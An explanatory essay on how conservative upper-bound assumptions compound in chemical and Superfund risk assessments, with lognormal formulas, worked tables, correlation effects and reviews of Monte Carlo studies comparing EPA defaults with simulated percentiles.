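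Newer evidence suggests that people vary a good deal, but not by the same amount for every chemical. For effects other than cancer, EPA does allow for variation, typically by dividing the experimental dose by 10. Such a divisor, used to allow for a gap in knowledge, is called an uncertainty factor. Varshavsky, Rayasam and colleagues (2023), in *Current practice and recommendations for advancing how human variability and susceptibility are considered*, judged 10 too small and proposed 42. The UCSF Program on Reproductive Health and the Environment (2025) likewise told EPA that its factor of 10 underestimates human variability.

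Measurements for butadiene, a chemical used to make synthetic rubber, are less clear-cut. *Strain and Sex Variability in Liver, Kidney and Lung Levels of DNA Adducts* (2025) reviews them alongside new experiments on genetically varied mice. One biological marker varied more than tenfold in people, which would make a factor of 10 only marginally protective, but another varied about threefold. Earlier mouse studies gave factors of about 2 for one kind of DNA damage and 2 to 7.5 for butadiene's effect on haemoglobin. These markers reflect exposure and early damage, and people may differ further in whether damaged cells become tumours.

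Few chemicals have even this much data. According to *Characterizing common loss-of-function genes and their potential utility in assessing population variability* (2025), assessors still rely on default factors or probabilistic modelling, because testing many strains of mouse or many people's cells is too slow and expensive for routine use. The case for allowing for some variation in cancer risk is strong, since the implicit factor of 1 now used is almost certainly wrong, but the evidence for any particular replacement is much weaker.

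### Whether the errors cancel

Engineers add safety margins partly to cover failures that nobody has foreseen. Finkel suggested that conservative defaults may do the same for risk assessment, by design or by luck. He admitted that reaching a sensible answer through a series of errors is unsatisfying. But correcting only the errors that raise the estimate may make the result worse, so he wanted reformers to show that a proposed change improves the whole estimate, not just one step.

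The contaminated well shows how this could happen. Its cautious risk estimate is 48 times the typical one. Suppose residents inhale as much solvent in the shower as they drink, people vary as much as Finkel assumed, and the typical potency is right for the median person. The average risk at typical exposure is then 2 × 6.8, or about 14, times the typical estimate. The cautious figure is too high by a factor of 3.5 rather than 48, and replacing it with the typical figure would make the estimate too low by a factor of about 14. For a resident at the 97.5th percentile of susceptibility, even the cautious figure would be too low by a factor of about two.

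With different numbers, the errors would not come close to cancelling. A metal doesn't evaporate in the shower, so that correction would disappear. If a chemical causes tumours only through the male rat's kidney protein, the human risk is zero, and no allowance for extra exposure or susceptible people can change that. Finkel himself called it an "inescapable paradox" that uniform cautious rules produce estimates with very different margins. One estimate might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being too low and another a 1 in 10 chance, and a regulator who sees only the two estimates may spend money on the smaller risk. Offsetting errors are a good reason not to remove cautious defaults one at a time, but a regulator can't rely on the errors roughly cancelling for any particular chemical.

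Finkel pointed out that regulators weigh risks against costs, and that exaggerated cost estimates may also offset exaggerated risk estimates. In 1974 an industry study warned that OSHA's proposed limit on vinyl chloride would force PVC makers to raise prices by about 80% or shut down. By April 1975, after a court had upheld the rule, the main producers expected increases of about 5%. If industry often overestimates costs this much, an exaggerated risk estimate may still lead to a sensible decision. Vinyl chloride is one striking case, though, and Finkel acknowledged that nobody had compared predicted and actual costs in detail.

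Caution about tested chemicals cannot compensate for the ones nobody has tested. If a manufacturer replaces a solvent that has a high estimated potency with one that has no cancer studies, the calculated cancer risk falls to zero, even if the new solvent causes cancer.

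## How strongly upper bounds compound

Finkel's fifth point was that a chain of truly conservative steps may still give a reasonable estimate. Whether the estimate is reasonable depends on how likely several quantities are to be high at once. An assessor can calculate that likelihood exactly if the inputs are lognormal.

Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, described compounded conservatism, or "creeping safety", in terms of percentiles. When an assessor sets every input at the same percentile, p, the product lies at a higher percentile, p′, of the risk. The gap between p and p′ depends on the number of inputs, their relative uncertainties and the choice of p. Bogen thought a formula would explain the effect better than the numerical examples people often cited.

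### The formula for independent inputs

Suppose a risk is the product of n independent lognormal inputs, where input i has median mᵢ and spread σᵢ.

1. An upper bound that lies z standard deviations above the median on the logarithmic scale equals mᵢ × exp(zσᵢ). For the 95th percentile, z is 1.645.
2. Multiplying the upper bounds gives an estimate of (m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ) × exp(z × Σσᵢ), where Σσᵢ is the sum of the spreads.
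3. The true risk is also lognormal, because a product of independent lognormal quantities is lognormal, as QuantEcon's *Fault Tree Uncertainties* explains. Its median is m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ. The squares of the spreads add, so its spread is √(Σσᵢ²).
4. The estimate therefore lies z × Σσᵢ ÷ √(Σσᵢ²) standard deviations above the median risk.

If Φ is the function that converts a number of standard deviations into a percentile, the level of conservatism is

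level = Φ(z × Σσᵢ ÷ √(Σσᵢ²))

and when all the spreads are equal, this becomes

level = Φ(z√n)

The compounding arises because multiplying upper bounds adds the inputs' spreads, giving Σσᵢ, while the combined spread is √(Σσᵢ²). For two inputs with spreads of 0.3 and 0.4, the combined spread is 0.5, but multiplying the upper bounds implies 0.7.

The table gives results for inputs with equal spreads, each set at its 95th percentile. The last column shows a mistaken rule that some critics used.

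| Inputs | Standard deviations above the median | Level of conservatism | Chance that the true risk is higher | Chance under the mistaken rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.64 | 95% | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 2.33 | 99.0% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 2.85 | 99.8% | 1 in 460 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 4 | 3.29 | 99.95% | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 160,000 |
| 5 | 3.68 | 99.99% | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3.2 million |

The spread cancels out of the formula, so these levels are the same whether the inputs are uncertain by 10% or by a factor of 10. The formula also gives the percentile to use for each input if the product is to be a 95th percentile. This is about the 77th with five such inputs and about the 83rd with three.

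### The mistaken probability rule

The mistaken rule is that if each of n inputs has a 5% chance of being too low, the product has a 0.05ⁿ chance of being too low. Finkel, who cited a 1987 draft by the consultancy Environ for this argument, called it a short-cut that "borders on an exercise in sleight-of-hand".

The rule gives the probability that every input exceeds its upper bound, but the true risk can exceed the estimate even when only one input does, if that input is far enough above its bound to outweigh the others. With two equally uncertain inputs, the true risk exceeds the estimate in 100 cases out of 10,000. Both inputs are above their bounds in 25 of those cases, and only one is in the other 75.

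Finkel calculated that multiplying three lognormal inputs set at their 95th percentiles gives a 99.8th-percentile estimate, which has about a 1 in 500 chance of being too low. He compared this with the 1 in 3 million chance given by the mistaken rule of multiplying the inputs' 5% chances together, but that figure is for five inputs. For three inputs, the rule gives 1 in 8,000, which understates the chance by a factor of about 18. For five, it understates the chance by a factor of nearly 400. Finkel was right that the rule is wrong, but his comparison exaggerated the error for three inputs.

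Even with the correction, multiplying 95th percentiles gives an estimate well above the 95th percentile of the risk. An assessor who multiplies five of them, intending a 1 in 20 chance that the estimate is too low, ends up with a 1 in 8,500 chance.

### How far the estimate is from the true upper bound

A percentile does not tell a regulator how much too high the estimate is. Cullen (1994), in *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, compared two measures. One is the percentile that the estimate reaches in the distribution of risk. The other is a ratio, F, which divides the estimate by the risk at the percentile the assessor used for the inputs. If the inputs are 95th percentiles, F is the estimate divided by the true 95th percentile of the risk. For independent lognormal inputs with equal spreads,

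F = exp(zσ(n − √n))

This ratio does depend on the spread. The next table uses σ = 1.

| Inputs | Estimate ÷ median risk | True 95th percentile ÷ median risk | F | Estimate ÷ mean risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 27 | 10 | 2.6 | 9.9 |
| 3 | 139 | 17 | 8.1 | 31 |
| 4 | 720 | 27 | 27 | 97 |
| 5 | 3,700 | 40 | 94 | 306 |

With five inputs, the estimate is 94 times the true 95th percentile, 306 times the mean and about 3,700 times the median. If the spreads are only 0.3, which puts each input's 95th percentile at 1.6 times its median, the level of conservatism is the same, and five inputs still give a 99.99th-percentile estimate. But the amount of conservatism is much smaller. F falls from 94 to 3.9, and the estimate is about 12 times the median.

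The measures can rank two estimates in opposite orders. Five inputs at their 75th percentiles give an estimate at about the 93rd percentile, 18 points higher. Five at their 95th percentiles give an estimate at the 99.99th, only 5 points higher. But with σ = 1, F is 6.5 in the first case and 94 in the second. Near the top of a distribution, a fraction of a percentile point can represent a large change in the risk, so differences between percentiles are a poor guide there.

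In the contaminated well example, where the spreads are smaller, the cautious estimate was 48 times the typical one. Suppose all four quantities are independent and lognormal, the typical values are medians, the 30 years in one home is a 90th percentile, and the cautious concentration, water intake and potency are 95th percentiles. Dividing the logarithm of each cautious-to-typical ratio by the z-score for its percentile gives spreads of 0.56 for concentration, 0.42 for intake, 0.94 for years and 0.65 for potency. The combined spread is 1.34. The logarithm of 48 is 3.9, so the cautious estimate is 2.9 standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.8th percentile. The true 95th percentile would be nine times the typical estimate, so the cautious estimate is a little over five times too high for an assessor who wanted a 95th percentile.

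Multiplying the low ends of several independent ranges together, and then the high ends, gives a range that is too wide at both ends. Grilo (2024), in *Expected value and uncertainty without full Monte Carlo*, gives the correct width for N independent lognormal inputs. If each input has the same ratio, r, between two percentiles, such as the 95th and the 5th, the ratio between those percentiles of the product is r raised to the power √N. For five inputs that each span a factor of 10, the correct range spans a factor of about 170, while multiplying the ends gives a range that spans a factor of 100,000.

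An assessor who knows the distributions does not need to multiply upper bounds at all. *Frequentist and Bayesian approaches for food allergen risk assessment* calculates the chance of an allergic reaction directly from three lognormal distributions: the amount of food eaten, its contamination with the allergen, and the dose that triggers a reaction. The formula is

chance = 1 − Φ((μ_threshold − μ_food − μ_contamination) ÷ √(σ_threshold² + σ_food² + σ_contamination²))

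where each μ is the logarithm of a median. The denominator is the combined spread from step 3 of the derivation.

### Dominant inputs and mixed percentiles

Compounding is strongest when all the inputs are about equally uncertain. If one is much more uncertain than the rest, it determines most of the spread of the risk, and setting the others high adds little. Suppose one of five inputs has a spread of 2 and the others have spreads of 0.2. The spreads add up to 2.8, but the combined spread is 2.04, so multiplying the 95th percentiles gives an estimate at the 98.8th percentile. The estimate has about a 1 in 84 chance of being too low, compared with 1 in 8,500 when the spreads are equal, and F is 3.5.

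Cullen, cited by Ferson, Ginzburg and Akçakaya in *Whereof one cannot speak*, suggests that usually only a handful of variables are uncertain enough to affect the spread of the answer much. Upper bounds in an assessment with fifteen inputs may therefore compound as they would in one with three or four.

Most assessments also leave some inputs at central values. In 1994, Finkel criticised EPA for implying that its estimates were 95th-percentile upper bounds when they combined several upper-bound inputs with others that were not conservative. If two of five equally uncertain inputs are set at their 95th percentiles and the other three at their medians, the estimate is at the 93rd percentile. Setting a third input at its 95th percentile raises the estimate to the 98.6th.

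The nuclear safety guide advises setting two inputs near the 95th percentile and the rest at their means. For five independent lognormal inputs with spreads of 0.3, this puts the estimate at the 95.3rd percentile, very close to what an assessor would probably want. With spreads of 1, the estimate reaches the 98.4th percentile because the means are well above the medians. The advice is therefore a good rule of thumb when uncertainties are modest.

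In *The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA, 2018) says that assessing combined conservatism is "very hard to do by expert judgement". An assessor would have to imagine a distribution for every input, combine them all while allowing for any links between them, and then choose input values that put the result at the right point in the combined distribution. EFSA considers a probabilistic calculation much more reliable.

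### Correlated inputs

Independence matters a great deal. If inputs tend to be high together, a combination of high values is less far-fetched. When every pair of logarithms has the same correlation, ρ, and the spreads are equal, the level of conservatism is

level = Φ(z × √(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)))

For five inputs at their 95th percentiles, each with σ = 1, the results are as follows.

| Correlation | Level of conservatism | Estimate ÷ true 95th percentile | Estimate ÷ mean risk |
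|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 94 | 306 |
| 0.25 | 99.5% | 21 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 98.3% | 6.4 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 95% | 1 | 0.014 |

The estimate is the same in every row, about 3,700 times the median. Correlation widens the distribution of the true risk, which raises its 95th percentile and raises its mean even faster. At a correlation of 0.5, the estimate has about a 1 in 60 chance of being too low but is only twice the mean. With perfect correlation, the conservatism does not compound, and the estimate is far below the mean.

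Finkel suggested that some errors might be correlated. For example, an assessor who overlooks an indirect route of exposure may underestimate both the average concentration people encounter and the number of people exposed. He gave no measurement of how strong such correlations are, so the example shows only that assuming independence may exaggerate compounding.

Correlation can also make upper bounds compound more strongly. EFSA points out that children typically eat less than adults, so food consumption is correlated with body weight. A dose calculation multiplies by consumption and divides by weight, so the two partly offset each other. Almost nobody combines very high consumption with very low body weight. If the correlation between the logarithms of consumption and of 1 ÷ weight is −0.5, two equally uncertain inputs at their 95th percentiles give a 99.95th-percentile estimate, the same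 as four independent ones.

### When the mean overtakes the upper bounds

As its spread grows, the mean of a lognormal quantity eventually overtakes any fixed percentile. With n independent inputs of equal spread, the estimate is exp(nzσ) times the median and the mean is exp(nσ²/2) times the median, so

estimate ÷ mean = exp(nσ(z − σ/2))

The ratio rises with σ until σ = z and then falls, reaching 1 at σ = 2z, which is 3.29 for 95th-percentile inputs. The table gives the ratio for five inputs.

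| Spread of each input (σ) | 95th percentile ÷ median, one input | Product of five 95th percentiles ÷ mean risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 33 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 306 |
| 1.645 | 15 | 866 |
| 2 | 27 | 632 |
| 3 | 139 | 8.8 |
| 3.29 | 224 | 1 |
| 4 | 720 | 0.0008 |

Beyond the crossover, each input's 95th percentile is below its mean. Finkel argued in 1994 that in this range, a longer chain of upper bounds makes the estimate less conservative relative to the mean, which "seriously undermines" the complaint about cascading conservatism. The mathematics is correct, but it applies only to very uncertain inputs. At the crossover, an input's 95th percentile is 224 times its median, whereas no cautious value in the well calculation was more than 3.3 times the typical one. For spreads below the crossover of 3.29, each additional upper bound moves the estimate further above the mean.

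Finkel's 1989 example falls on that side of the crossover. He considered three inputs, each uncertain by a "factor of 100", and made three claims about them:

- The product of the three 95th percentiles is much larger than the mean risk.
- The mean risk is much larger than the true 95th percentile.
- The product of three 90th percentiles is barely conservative compared with the mean.

His factor covers about two standard deviations in each direction, so σ is ln(100) ÷ 2, or 2.3. By the formula, the product of three 95th percentiles is then 30 times the mean, which is itself 4 times the true 95th percentile. The product of three 90th percentiles is 2.5 times the mean. All three claims hold if 2.5 times the mean counts as barely conservative.

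In this example, only about 1 outcome in 43 is at least as high as the mean, because very rare, very large values account for most of the mean. Those values may be impossible for a quantity with a ceiling, such as a probability. Whether the mean is the right standard depends partly on how much large errors matter.

Readers need to check what an author means by a "factor". In 1994 Finkel used it to mean one standard deviation instead of the earlier two. If a quantity is uncertain by a factor of 25 and that factor means one standard deviation, its spread is 3.2 and its mean and 95th percentile are nearly equal, as Finkel reported. If the factor means two standard deviations, the spread is 1.6 and the 95th percentile is almost four times the mean.

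### Adding upper bounds

Assessors also add risks, for example when a site contains several carcinogens. In *Plausible Upper Bounds*, Cogliano (1997) examined whether the true total risk could plausibly be as high as the sum of the upper bounds, and whether that sum gives a misleading idea of the total. Four case studies indicated that the sum becomes "increasingly improbable, but not misleading" as the number of risks grows.

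The lognormal formulas suggest why. If every risk has σ = 1, each 95th percentile is 3.1 times its mean. Adding these upper bounds gives 3.1 times the mean total, whether there are two risks or fifty. Multiplying n of them gives 3.1ⁿ times the product of the means. As more independent risks are added, the true total becomes less likely to reach the sum of the upper bounds, because the risks partly average out. With many risks and none that dominates, the total is usually close to its mean.

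A sum of lognormal 95th percentiles can be no more than 3.9 times the mean total, because the ratio of a lognormal's 95th percentile to its mean is never higher than 3.9, which it reaches at σ = 1.645. This limit is consistent with the factor of 2 to 5 that EPA has acknowledged for mixtures.

Cogliano concluded that assessors can adjust a sum of risks downward to get a more plausible upper bound or even a central estimate. The right adjustment depends on how many risks there are, whether they are independent, whether their effects really add, and the shapes of their distributions. This adjustment would not remove earlier compounding, so if each risk is itself a product of several upper bounds, the total still contains all the excess from multiplying them.

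### Unknown distributions and unknown dependence

All the exact percentiles for products assume lognormal inputs. One argument for this assumption is that, by the central limit theorem, a product of many independent factors tends towards a lognormal distribution under certain conditions. *Issues in Using Human Variability Distributions to Estimate Low-Dose Risk* disputes that this argument applies to differences in people's susceptibility, because nobody has identified the factors or shown that their effects multiply. It also rejects the more common argument that lognormal distributions fit the data well, since other distributions can fit as well or better. Distributions that agree in the middle may differ greatly in the tails, where compounded estimates lie.

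If the inputs are independent, their percentiles limit the chance that the estimate is too low, even when their distributions are unknown. Take five inputs at their 95th percentiles. The true risk must exceed the estimate if all five inputs exceed their bounds, which has a probability of 1 in 3.2 million. It can exceed the estimate only if at least one input exceeds its bound, which has a probability of 23%. The mistaken rule therefore gives the smallest possible chance of the estimate being too low. The lognormal figure, 1 in 8,500, is between these limits, and the true figure depends on how far above its bound an input can go.

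If the dependence between the inputs is also unknown, the probability that the true product exceeds the product of the bounds could be as high as the sum of the separate probabilities, or 25%. Reaching that limit would require the inputs to exceed their bounds on different occasions, each time by enough to outweigh the other four. That is an extreme case, but an assessor who knows neither the distributions nor the dependence can guarantee only 75% conservatism for the product.

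EFSA gives a worked example of this method, called probability bounds analysis. It considers the worst-case daily dose of melamine, an industrial chemical, for a one-year-old child eating chocolate made with contaminated milk powder.

| Input | Value used | Chance that the true worst case is more extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Melamine in milk powder | 3,750 mg per kg | At most 3.5% |
| Milk powder in chocolate | 29.5% by weight | At most 2% |
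| Chocolate eaten in a day | 95 grams | At most 2.5% |
| Child's body weight | 5.6 kg | At most 2% |
| Dose per kg of body weight | 18.8 mg | At most 10% |

EFSA also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws each input at random from its distribution. It gave a median worst-case dose of 10.6 mg and a 97.5th percentile of 14.8 mg, so the chance of exceeding 18.8 mg was below 2.5%. The guaranteed bound of 10% was much too pessimistic, but the simulation needed complete distributions for all four inputs. EFSA had chosen these for illustration, without carefully collecting expert judgements.

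Ferson and colleagues developed a fuller version of this method, in which an assessor draws upper and lower limits around each unknown distribution and calculates limits for the result. Their example added four quantities. One was lognormal with imprecise parameters, one had only a minimum, maximum and most likely value, one had a few measurements, and one had a fully specified distribution. The mean of the total could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.3, and extreme totals could be much more likely than in a calculation that assumed a single distribution for each input. Replacing missing distributions with standard ones can therefore make an estimate look more conservative than it is.

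Their method could assume either independence or nothing about dependence, but could not use a known correlation. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues later reviewed ways to include such partial knowledge in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*. Regulators have begun to use the simple version. For *Risks for animal and human health related to the presence of polychlorinated naphthalenes* (2024), a report on a group of industrial pollutants, EFSA combined judgements from three exposure experts and three toxicologists in every possible pairing. The method allows for any degree of dependence between the uncertainties, but its limits are much wider than those a full probabilistic assessment would give.

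## What simulations of real exposure assessments found

The formulas for compounding are simplest when every input is an upper bound, but real assessments mix upper bounds with averages. In the 1990s, several analysts measured how conservative the results were. They replaced the fixed inputs in an official exposure calculation with distributions, then ran a Monte Carlo simulation to see how many simulated people had a higher risk than the official estimate.

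### The reasonable maximum exposure

Whether an estimate is too high depends on what EPA was aiming for. At Superfund sites, EPA uses the "reasonable maximum exposure", meant to represent someone whose exposure is high but still plausible. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, derived a more precise target from two EPA policies. Under these policies, the cancer risk remaining after a cleanup should be between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, and no more than 5–10% of the people potentially exposed should have a risk above the goal. (The abstract in a US Energy Department database gives the upper limit as 10⁻¹, apparently a misprint for the usual 10⁻⁴.) On this reading, the estimate should be between the 90th and 95th percentiles.

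Burmaster and Harris argued that EPA's guidance combined so many conservative assumptions that it required cleanups to be far more protective than the agency's own policy did. Someone who thinks the 95th percentile is the right target could make the same complaint. Both men worked for consultancies, Alceon and Environ. Environ had also produced the 1987 draft that Finkel criticised for multiplying small probabilities together.

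EPA has sometimes described its target more loosely. Its 1992 exposure guidelines placed the "high end" of exposure between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles, while later draft guidance for Superfund suggested the 95th (Simon, 1999, *Two-Dimensional Monte Carlo Simulation and Beyond*). An estimate at the 99th percentile is therefore too high by Burmaster and Harris's standard but acceptable under the 1992 guidelines.

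### EPA's default values for residents

Dawoud and Purucker, who worked for the contractor that managed cleanups at several US Energy Department sites, tested EPA's default exposure values in *Quantitative Uncertainty Analysis of Superfund Residential Risk Pathway Models* (1996). Their simulations varied quantities such as years in the home, water and soil intake, breathing rate and body weight. They held the contaminant's concentration and toxicity fixed, so the results do not depend on a particular site. The table gives EPA's default estimate divided by the simulated 95th percentile.

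| Route of exposure | Carcinogens | Other toxic chemicals | Radioactive substances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinking groundwater | 1.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Breathing vapour from household water | 1.8 | 1.3 | – |
| Skin contact with water | 1.3 | 1.0 | – |
| Swallowing soil | 3.3 | 7.2 (adults), 1.6 (children) | 6.0 |
| Breathing dust and vapour from soil | 1.8 | 1.3 | – |
| Skin contact with soil | 1.8 | 0.7 | – |
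| External radiation from soil | – | – | 1.3 |

Thirteen of the 16 ratios are below 2. For a carcinogen in drinking water, which uses the same calculation as the contaminated well, the default estimate is at about the 98th percentile. It is 10 times the median and about 5 times the mean, based on a calculation from the same distributions.

The compounding is mild partly because the defaults are not all 95th percentiles. In these distributions, 30 years in one home is at about the 93rd percentile and two litres of water a day is at about the 88th. EPA's default body weight of 70 kg is only slightly cautious, since the simulated mean was 77 kg. The result also depends mostly on one input, years in the home, which accounted for 77% of the variation. Water intake accounted for another 18%. EPA's 2014 changes to the defaults would lower the ratio for drinking water only slightly, from 1.6 to 1.5.

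The result therefore depends heavily on the distribution used for years in the home. Dawoud and Purucker used one for homeowners, who stay for an average of 11.4 years. The same housing study gave an average of 4.6 years for all households, including renters. With the distribution for all households, 30 years would be at about the 98th percentile, and the lognormal formula would give a ratio of about 3.5 for drinking water instead of 1.6.

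The three ratios above 2 all involve swallowing soil, and the largest results partly from the simulation's own assumptions. EPA assumed that an adult swallows 100 milligrams of soil a day, all of it contaminated. Dawoud and Purucker assumed that no adult swallows more than 50 milligrams a day and that at most half of it is contaminated, so EPA's estimate for adults was about four times the highest dose in the simulation. There was little evidence for the cap of 50 milligrams. One paper had suggested an average of 25, and other studies indicated that 50 was probably an overestimate, but neither finding establishes a maximum.

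For skin contact with soil, the default could be too low. The amount of soil that sticks to skin varies so much that it accounted for 96% of the variation in the estimate for non-cancer effects, and EPA's value for that amount was too low to reach the 95th percentile.

Dawoud and Purucker called the groundwater defaults "reasonable approximations of the upper percentiles" in their results but "highly conservative" in their conclusions. The first description fits most of their numbers better.

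### Tests at individual sites

EPA staff also found modest overshoots at real sites. Smith (1994), in *Use of Monte Carlo simulation for human exposure assessment*, studied an industrial site in the northeastern United States where people could drink solvents in their water and absorb or inhale them in the shower. The simulation varied the concentrations, contact rates and frequency of exposure. The reasonable maximum exposure gave a non-cancer risk between the 90th and 95th percentiles, where Burmaster and Harris thought it should be. The cancer risk was between the 95th percentile and the maximum, a range too wide to show how much compounding there was.

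Simon, an EPA employee writing in a private capacity, studied people who ate fish from Lake Hartwell, on the border of Georgia and South Carolina. From 1955 to 1977, a capacitor factory upstream discharged waste water containing PCBs, long-lasting industrial chemicals that build up in fish. The standard method, which uses a reasonable maximum exposure, gave a lifetime cancer risk of 3.9 in 1,000. The simulation gave a 95th percentile of 2.7 in 1,000 and a median of 2.2 in 10,000, so the standard estimate was 1.4 times the 95th percentile and 18 times the median.

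That method multiplied few upper bounds together. Its meal size and number of meals were averages from a survey of anglers. Its PCB concentration was an upper confidence limit on the average, but only about 1.2 times the average. The only input far above a typical value was the 30 years of exposure. Replacing it with nine years still gave a risk five times the simulated median, because a few anglers ate much more fish than the rest and raised the averages. Six of the 52 anglers ate about 15 fish meals a month, while the others typically ate about two.

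The survey covered only 52 anglers, one of whom reported eating 1,200 grams of fish at a sitting. Simon thought it probably overstated how much fish people ate. Both the standard estimate and the simulation relied on the survey, so an overstatement would raise both and might hardly change the ratio between them.

A more realistic model of the lake made a much bigger difference. Earlier modelling had predicted that clean sediment would bury the contaminated mud and that PCBs in the fish would fall to negligible levels within 20 years. When Simon followed each hypothetical angler through life and let the PCB concentration in the fish change, the estimated risks were roughly a tenth of those from the other simulations. The standard method assumes that the concentration stays constant for 30 years, and replacing the other inputs with distributions doesn't correct that assumption.

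Finley and Paustenbach (1994), in *The Benefits of Probabilistic Exposure Assessment*, reported larger overestimates. They examined volatile chemicals in tap water, airborne dioxin that gets into food, and cleanup levels for dioxin in soil. The standard method nearly always overestimated the risk to a person at the 95th percentile, by a factor of up to 5. In assessments with ten or more exposure variables, its estimate often matched the risk to a person at the 99.9th percentile. These results are not fully independent of Dawoud and Purucker's, because Dawoud and Purucker took several of their distributions from papers by Finley and from Smith.

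Cullen reanalysed five published simulations and found that conservatism compounded "dramatically" in some cases and much less in others. The National Academies' *Approaches to Accounting for Uncertainty* cites this result and concludes that the real extent of the problem is unclear.

### Comparisons across Superfund sites

The largest study, *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins, 1997), recalculated risks at 141 Superfund sites using mean values for concentration, exposure duration and ingestion rate in place of EPA's conservative ones. EPA's values gave risk estimates 27 times as high as the means did.

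This figure is roughly the ratio of EPA's estimate to the mean risk, so it can't be compared directly with the ratios in the table, which use the 95th percentile. An estimate can be several times the mean and still be close to the 95th percentile, as the default for drinking water is. The ratio of 27 is still much larger than the 5 for drinking water. One likely reason is that Viscusi and colleagues also changed the concentration, which Dawoud and Purucker held fixed.

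Viscusi and Hamilton (1997), in *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund*, give more detail for 67 sites with available average concentrations. For each site, they took the highest risk from swallowing soil or groundwater.

| | EPA's values | Mean values |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk across sites | 38 in 1,000 | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| Median risk across sites | 1.9 in 1,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 |
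| Sites above 1 in 10,000 (cleanup normally required) | 94% | 54% |
| Sites between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million (cleanup discretionary) | 5% | 43% |
| Sites below 1 in a million (cleanup generally not pursued) | 1% | 3% |

Replacing conservative exposure assumptions with mean values lowered the average risk estimate by a factor of 20 and the median by a factor of 17. More than half the sites were still above EPA's usual threshold for cleanup, so the case for action at most sites did not depend on the conservative assumptions.

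The expected number of cancers fell much less. When Viscusi and Hamilton used mean concentrations and mean intake per kilogram of body weight, the total at 99 sites dropped from 699 to 204, a factor of 3.4. Part of that drop came from also assuming that cancers take ten years to develop and discounting future cases at 3% a year, which by itself removes at least a quarter of the total. They did not list time in the home among the inputs they changed. Shorter stays lower each resident's risk, but they don't lower the total if somebody else moves in.

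Viscusi and Hamilton also simulated the distribution of risk at 86 sites. At nearly two-thirds of them, EPA's estimate for the highest-risk ingestion route was in the 99th percentile. This is good evidence that estimates often exceeded the 90th–95th percentile target.

Later accounts made the findings sound stronger. Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, described the results for the 141 sites as "beyond the 99.99th percentile". It credited Cullen with finding estimates above the 99th percentile but didn't mention the cases in which conservatism compounded only slightly. Viscusi illustrated the effect by multiplying the inputs' 5% chances together, which is a mistake. Two trade association studies in the same survey, by the Chemical Manufacturers Association and the Michigan Manufacturers Association, reported only that the official estimates were above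 the 95th percentile, so the most extreme claims did not come from industry groups.

### Assumptions outside the simulations

Dawoud and Purucker, Smith, and Simon all kept the toxicity figures fixed, and Viscusi and colleagues changed only exposure inputs, so their results describe conservatism in exposure, not in the whole risk estimate. These percentiles understate how conservative the full estimate is if the potency figure is also an upper bound, but if that figure is too low, the full estimate may not be conservative at all.

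The simulations were also run with the exposure scenario fixed, so they could not correct the estimate for a site where nobody would live. According to Viscusi and Hamilton, EPA analysts assumed that homes would be built on any Superfund site where they could be, without considering how likely this was.

Viscusi and Hamilton quote Stephen Breyer's account of a waste dump in southern New Hampshire, where the parties disputed whether to spend about $9.3 million on the last stage of cleanup. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of its soil on 70 days a year, and the extra work would have raised this to 245 days. But the site was a swamp, no children played there, and future building seemed unlikely. The cleanup decisions in Viscusi and Hamilton's sample date from 1991–92. EPA changed its policy on future land use in 1995, according to *The Superfund Debate* in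 Issues in Science and Technology, so the sample may not represent later practice.

The choice of exposure scenario can affect a risk estimate more than any compounding within that scenario. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) includes a case study of air pollution from an industrial plant. EPA's screening method gave a maximum cancer risk of 5 to 10 in 1,000 for someone exposed for 70 years at the predicted point of highest concentration, 200 metres from the centre of the plant. A reassessment with better data on the site and its chemicals gave a risk of between 3 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million at the nearest home. The estimates differ at least 17-fold because the reassessment used a different location and new chemical data as well as more realistic exposure inputs.

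Some of the distributions had weak support. Dawoud and Purucker had no agreed distribution for how much buildings shield people from radiation in the soil, so they used professional judgement and let shielding range from none to complete. They also ignored correlations between inputs. Simon assumed a correlation of 0.65 between body weight and meal size in some simulations, but the angler survey had not collected the data to check this.

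Many simulations mix variability with uncertainty. If an analyst draws years in the home and the shielding factor together, the 95th percentile is neither the exposure that 5% of residents exceed nor a 95% confidence limit for any one resident. Simon separated the two with a two-dimensional simulation, which first varies the anglers and then varies the uncertain quantity for each one. When uncertainty about fish consumption was included, the risk to an angler at the 95th percentile was between 1.8 and 3.3 in 1,000. The official estimate of 3.9 in 1,000 was above that range, so its modest overshoot was not just a result of mixing variability with uncertainty.

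### Simulation in current practice

Regulators now run some of these simulations themselves. For *Cumulative dietary risk characterisation of pesticides* (2020), EFSA and a Dutch institute simulated daily exposure to two groups of pesticides that affect the nervous system, one of 47 substances and one of 100. They used different software and got very similar results. The European Commission and member states had set the 99.9th percentile of exposure as the threshold for regulatory consideration. They chose this level openly, whereas Finley and Paustenbach's estimates often reached it as a by-product of combining defaults. The calculated 99.9th percentile probably corresponds to an even higher percentile of real exposure, because even the more refined of the two sets of assumptions was deliberately conservative.

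Other assessors do not run a full simulation but still avoid upper bounds. *Aggregate Consumer Exposure and Risk Assessment in the EU* (2026) estimates people's combined exposure to the additive Hostanox O 3 from several kinds of product. It warns that adding maximum or upper-percentile exposures can cause "gross overestimates for statistical reasons alone", and generally uses means for inputs other than the concentration. It keeps some cautious assumptions where data are missing, such as treating all food sold in cans or jars as canned.

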